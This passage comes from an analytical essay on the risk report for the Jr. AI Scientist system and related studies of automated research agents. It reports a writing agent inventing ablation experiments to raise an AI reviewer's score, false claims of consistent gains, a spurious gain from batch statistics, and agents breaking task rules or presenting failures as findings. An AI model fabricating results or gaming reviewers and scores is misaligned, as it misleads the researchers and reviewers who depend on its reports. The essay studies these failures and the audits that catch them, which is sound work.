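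The 2.4 points also leave out the uncertainty in the threshold. If the system also used only 100 known-class images, the threshold depends on the five or six lowest-scoring ones, and the acceptance rate at that threshold would have a standard error of about 2.2 points. In a simple model where the scores of known and foreign images follow bell curves of equal width and AUROC is about 91.5%, each one-point change in the acceptance rate moves FPR95 by nearly four points. The resulting error in FPR95 would be around eight points, more than the whole gain. The printed figures don't show how many known-class images the system used, so this may not apply, but it could matter more than everything else in the calculation.

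Repeated tries weaken the evidence further, because Stage 2 keeps only a version that beats the baseline. If every version were exactly as good as GL-MCM and each were tested on a fresh sample, about half would win by luck, and about 3% of those winners would lead by 5.2 points or more. The system produced six papers from this baseline, and if each had the same 3% chance, at least one would show such a lead about 17% of the time. This is only a rough guide to the effect of choosing among six, because Miyai and colleagues didn't pick the paper for its lead alone.

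In practice, the system may well have used the same 100 images every time, which would create a different problem. If those images happened to be easier than the 500 used for GL-MCM, every version, including the best one, would have had the same advantage over GL-MCM, and more trials wouldn't reveal it.

People also tune methods on benchmark results. *Gap-K%*, for example, uses a window of six tokens for one family of models and three for the others because those settings worked consistently well. The extension paper differs in that its sample was probably 100 and its search could run to 50 attempts.

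### Which errors could a reader have caught?

Any careful reader could have caught the false claim of consistent gains, since the paper's own results include a drop on SUN. A specialist who remembered what LoCoOp usually scores could have caught the wrong number of training images. Only someone with the code or the experimental records could have found the missing runs, the reversed schedule, the unused component, the subsection with no experiment and the inactive multi-scale analysis.

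Luo and colleagues measured how much access to logs and code helps a language model judge whether research by an AI scientist system contains flaws such as selective reporting or misuse of metrics. The model was right 51% of the time, about chance, when it had only the finished paper, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. They recommend that journals and conferences require both for research done by AI systems. Their test covered flaws in how a system conducted its research, so the figures may not apply exactly to invented experiments, but those are unlikely to be any easier to detect from a paper's text alone.

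Since then, researchers have automated the check that Miyai and colleagues did by hand. *ScientistOne* (2026) describes an audit that reruns the submitted program and compares its score with the one in the paper. Language models then look for code that breaks the rules of the task, check the references against bibliographic records, and compare the method section with the code. If a system records the source of each number as it writes, the audit can also calculate the share of numerical claims that match an entry in the experimental log. The p-values in the Nuisance-Prompt paper would have failed that test. The comparison of method and code would probably have caught the component that GL-MCM's extension never used.

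The inactive multi-scale analysis is harder to detect, because an auditor who only reads the code may find the relevant function and assume that it runs. ReAgent, the auditing system in *Beyond the Text* (2026), searches the code for evidence of each claim and also executes it, which should show whether a feature is active. Neither kind of audit is designed to check whether 100 images are enough, so the paper's figure of 29.8% passes if it matches the log.

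## What risks appeared during development, and which could be reduced?

Miyai and colleagues had problems at every stage of the pipeline. Most ideas failed, one apparent gain came from how the test was set up, and the writing agent invented experiments that an AI reviewer had asked for. Better inputs reduced some of the writing errors. False gains are harder to prevent because recognising one takes field knowledge that the coding agent didn't apply.

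### Most ideas failed

For each baseline, the system tried about ten ideas for every one that worked. A language model can propose an idea in seconds, but testing it takes much more computing time. Each idea can go through up to 50 Stage 2 iterations, so nine failed ideas can use 450 runs. The lightweight baselines kept this affordable. With a baseline that takes days to train, the same success rate would be too expensive for most university laboratories.

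DeepScientist had 21 successes from about 5,000 ideas, or 0.4%. This rate isn't directly comparable with Jr. AI Scientist's one in ten, because the two count different things. DeepScientist tested only about 1,100 of its ideas, so its rate per tested idea is 1.9%. It also aimed to beat the best existing methods, whereas Jr. AI Scientist needs only one variant that scores above its own run of the baseline. Jr. AI Scientist's rate is also uncertain, since three successes in roughly 30 attempts are compatible with a true rate from 2% to 27%.

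Rejecting bad ideas before testing them would save money, but language models are still poor at this. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) collected 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals for which experienced researchers had a clear preference. Claude Fable 5 picked the preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for human researchers. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had six models write proposals from the literature as it stood in 2025, then compared these proposals with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models fell well short of the researchers in both the literature they cited and the ideas they proposed. Both tests measure agreement with people, though, so a model could score poorly for favoring an unpopular idea that would work.

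Models have made more progress at choosing experiments for a given problem. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested 20 models and 24 human experts on eight machine-learning tasks. Each proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent wrote and ran the code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half the computing time of the best human attempt to reach the same score (a factor of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37).

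They also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the earlier results in the same run. The best models' error was about halfway between the error from repeating the last score and the unavoidable error from random variation. A system that predicted scores well would skip many of Jr. AI Scientist's failed trials.

Neither the 540 model submissions nor the human submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature. Most of the stronger submissions combined known components. Jr. AI Scientist aims for much the same kind of idea, so its failures should cost less as models improve.

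### A gain that came from the batches

In one attempt to improve GL-MCM, the coding agent wrote a method that used statistics of whole batches, which are groups of images that a program processes together. Using batch statistics is common in machine learning, and the code ran without errors. However, each batch in this test contained either only known images or only unknown ones, so these statistics carried information about which kind of image was in the batch.

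A small made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a detector scores three known and three unknown images, and a new "method" adds ten times the batch mean to every score:

| Batch | Original scores | Batch mean | New scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 0.50, 0.60, 0.70 | 0.60 | 6.50, 6.60, 6.70 |
| Unknown | 0.40, 0.55, 0.65 | 0.53 | 5.73, 5.88, 5.98 |

There are nine ways to pair a known image with an unknown one. Originally, the known image has the higher score in six of these pairs, so the AUROC is 6/9, or about 67%. With the new scores, it is higher in all nine, so the AUROC is 100%, even though the detector has gained no information about any image. If all six images were in one batch, each would receive the same bonus, and the AUROC would return to 67%.

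The trick works even with a weak detector, because averaging cancels the differences between individual images. Suppose the scores of known and unknown images follow bell curves of equal width, with known images scoring half a standard deviation higher on average. The AUROC for single images is then about 64%. With 100 images per batch, a known batch has a higher mean than an unknown one more than 99.9% of the time. Adding a large multiple of the batch mean to each score would therefore bring the AUROC on this test close to 100%.

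In practice, known and unknown images would arrive mixed together or one at a time, and the gain would disappear. One check is to shuffle both kinds into the same batches, or to process one image at a time, and see whether the gain remains. This is easy to do for GL-MCM, but someone first has to suspect that the batches are causing the gain, and other false gains may have different causes.

Miyai and colleagues expect such gains to persist even as coding agents improve. This is plausible because the program worked as the agent intended, produced a results file and beat the baseline, which is all that Stage 2 requires. A better programmer could write the same method in cleaner code. To reject the method, the agent would have to know how the images were grouped and why a real detector can't rely on that grouping.

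### Experiments invented for a reviewer

In the clearest case of fabrication, an AI reviewer reasonably asked for more ablation studies. The writing agent added some that had never been run, and the review score rose.

The order of the pipeline encourages the writing agent to invent results. The system reviews the draft after the experimental stages are over, so the agent can't respond to criticism by running a missing ablation. It can leave the criticism unanswered or write something that appears to answer it, and the reviewer can't distinguish an invented result from a real one.

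Telling the agent not to invent data helped less than giving it the results in a structured form, with the ablation tables already filled in. This is probably because the instruction alone leaves the agent with a gap in the paper and no real results to fill it.

Structured results didn't end the problem. The finished GL-MCM extension still has a subsection that no experiment supports, and the LoCoOp extension reports three runs when there was only one. A more direct solution would be to send each request for an experiment back to Stage 3 and let the writing agent mention only logged ablations. The agent could then respond to the reviewer honestly, though this would take more computing time.

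### Citations and overstated results

The writing agent chose citations by reading only abstracts. An abstract gives a paper's main claim but often leaves out the detail another paper would cite it for, so the agent cited real papers where they didn't belong. The later comparison with the baseline paper's reference list helps most with the old method and its background, which the human authors had already covered, and less with whatever is new in the extension. Some irrelevant citations remained in the finished papers.

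The agent also edited the bibliography files. A changed entry can give a real paper the wrong details or describe a paper that doesn't exist, though the three selected papers contained no invented references. Ordinary software can largely prevent such errors by making the bibliography read-only or comparing it with a saved copy after each revision. Checking whether a paper supports the sentence that cites it is harder, because a person or program has to read the paper.

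Overstated results are harder to fix because the numbers may be right while the sentence describing them is wrong. A false claim of consistent gains in the GL-MCM extension remained after three rounds of reflection, in which the agent is supposed to check the text against the results.

The wording of the published feedback prompt may partly explain the overclaiming in the papers. In it, the team tells the agent to check for falsification, but also to rephrase overstated claims instead of flagging them. An agent that follows the second instruction can change "consistently better" to "generally better" without leaving a note for a person who might have asked what the claim was based on. Softer wording also doesn't fix a claim about an experiment that never happened. The link between the prompt and the overclaiming is an inference. Testing it would mean running the same drafts through a version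 of the prompt that requires a list of doubtful claims.

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* reports similar behaviour in another team's system. The system's recurring problems included a tendency to declare success despite obvious failure, and too little knowledge of the field. It was built mainly on Gemini 2.5 Pro, so neither problem is likely to be specific to Claude Sonnet 4.

### Reviewers who see only the text

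Most AI reviewers read only the paper, so a system can raise its score by changing the text without improving the research. Miyai and colleagues call this review-score hacking. It can happen without anyone intending it, because a pipeline that revises a paper in response to such a reviewer will tend to produce whatever the reviewer scores highly. The invented ablations are an example.

In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested deliberate fabrication by having an AI agent write papers about experiments that never took place and submitting them to AI reviewers. Many of the papers received scores high enough for acceptance. Some reviews raised doubts about a paper's integrity but still gave it a favourable score, so a conference that sorts papers by score could miss those warnings. The safeguards they tried helped only a little.

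Access to the logs and code helps more, although the language model in Luo and colleagues' test was still wrong in about a quarter of cases when it had both. The newer audits in *ScientistOne* and *Beyond the Text*, which run the submitted code, should be good at catching invented ablations, because no program or log entry would match the claimed result. They are less suited to catching the batch-statistics gain, because the code would run, the score would match the log, and an honest method section would describe what the program does. An auditor would object only if the task's rules banned batch statistics, or if it understood the problem well enough to see why they should be banned.

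### Do newer agents still produce false gains?

The coding agent in Jr. AI Scientist dates from May 2025, and much stronger agents were available by late 2026. Jaffe and Sherburn provide the best evidence against the team's forecast. They checked whether submissions had obtained their scores in ways the task didn't allow, and found no violations in the official submissions of Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.0.

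They credit this partly to their precautions. They wrote the prompts to discourage cheating, and during development people and AI agents tried to break each task. The models being tested never wrote experiment code or saw the test data. A monitor read every proposed experiment, and a fixed script computed the scores. Jr. AI Scientist's coding agent has much more freedom, since it writes the script that runs the new method and can edit any file in its working directory.

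In a version closer to that arrangement, one model, Claude Opus 4.8, both designed and coded the experiments without a monitor. The scored submission broke the rules in 1 of 48 runs. That is still a low rate, but the test set remained inaccessible to the model.

The check could also undercount violations, because Opus 5.5 did the auditing and people confirmed only the cases it flagged. The most common violation among invalid submissions was training on the validation data, which every task explicitly forbids. The batch-statistics method broke no written rule of that kind, so a low rate of rule-breaking is weak evidence that invalid gains like that one are rare.

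In the same experiments, the strongest human participants first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. Jaffe and Sherburn conclude that models are worse than experts at judging whether a result is significant. Jr. AI Scientist has the same weakness, since it accepts the first version that beats the baseline, however small the gain.

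Research without a ready-made score is harder still. On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method and the validation data. The two models they tested built their own tests in almost every run. The models' efficiency fell by roughly half, although with so few tasks the drop wasn't statistically significant. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly built its tests from its own training data, and these tests often predicted the real score poorly. An agent that relies on such a test can easily mistake a better score on it for a real improvement.

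The research group Epoch AI found that a current model made an error much like the batch-statistics one. The group gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe in *We tried to automate Epoch* how GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other language models and set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. As in the batch-statistics case, the agent treated an effect of the experiment's design as a fact about the thing it was studying, though here the result was a false weakness rather than a false gain.

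GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 met 65% of Epoch's criteria on average. Hong (2026) tested newer models in November for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none of the six reached the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The models tended to rely on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings.

So far, the forecast holds for errors that take judgment to recognise. Agents have become much better at optimising a well-defined score, and strict test design keeps most of them from breaking explicit rules. But Epoch's example is only one case, and nobody seems to have given the newer models the GL-MCM task with its unmixed batches. That experiment would be cheap and would test the forecast directly.

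### The team's advice

Miyai and colleagues advise against using Jr. AI Scientist to write papers for real submission. This is the right advice, given the fabrications in the papers they selected. It applies even if a person reads each paper before submitting it, because reading alone won't expose an invented ablation.

The team decided to release the code gradually and invites questions and comments on the project's GitHub page. A slow release gives journals and conferences some time to prepare, but it can do little else because others could already build a similar system. The code for AI Scientist-v2, which the system builds on, is public, and the report describes the remaining stages and prompts in enough detail to recreate them.

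*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* also argues that developers of such systems should tell the public how they fail, because otherwise people will overestimate what the systems can do. Little evidence was available at the time. Xiangru Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Prioritizing Safeguarding Over Autonomy*, had discussed mainly hypothetical risks. Beel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist*, had tested the first AI Scientist as outside researchers and found that 42% of its experiments failed because of coding errors. Luo and colleagues had also worked as outside researchers, on systems without modern coding agents.

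Outside testers can run a finished system and inspect its output, but they don't see what its developers discarded. The batch-statistics method is not in any of the three published papers, so without the risk report, nobody outside the team would have known that the system had produced it.
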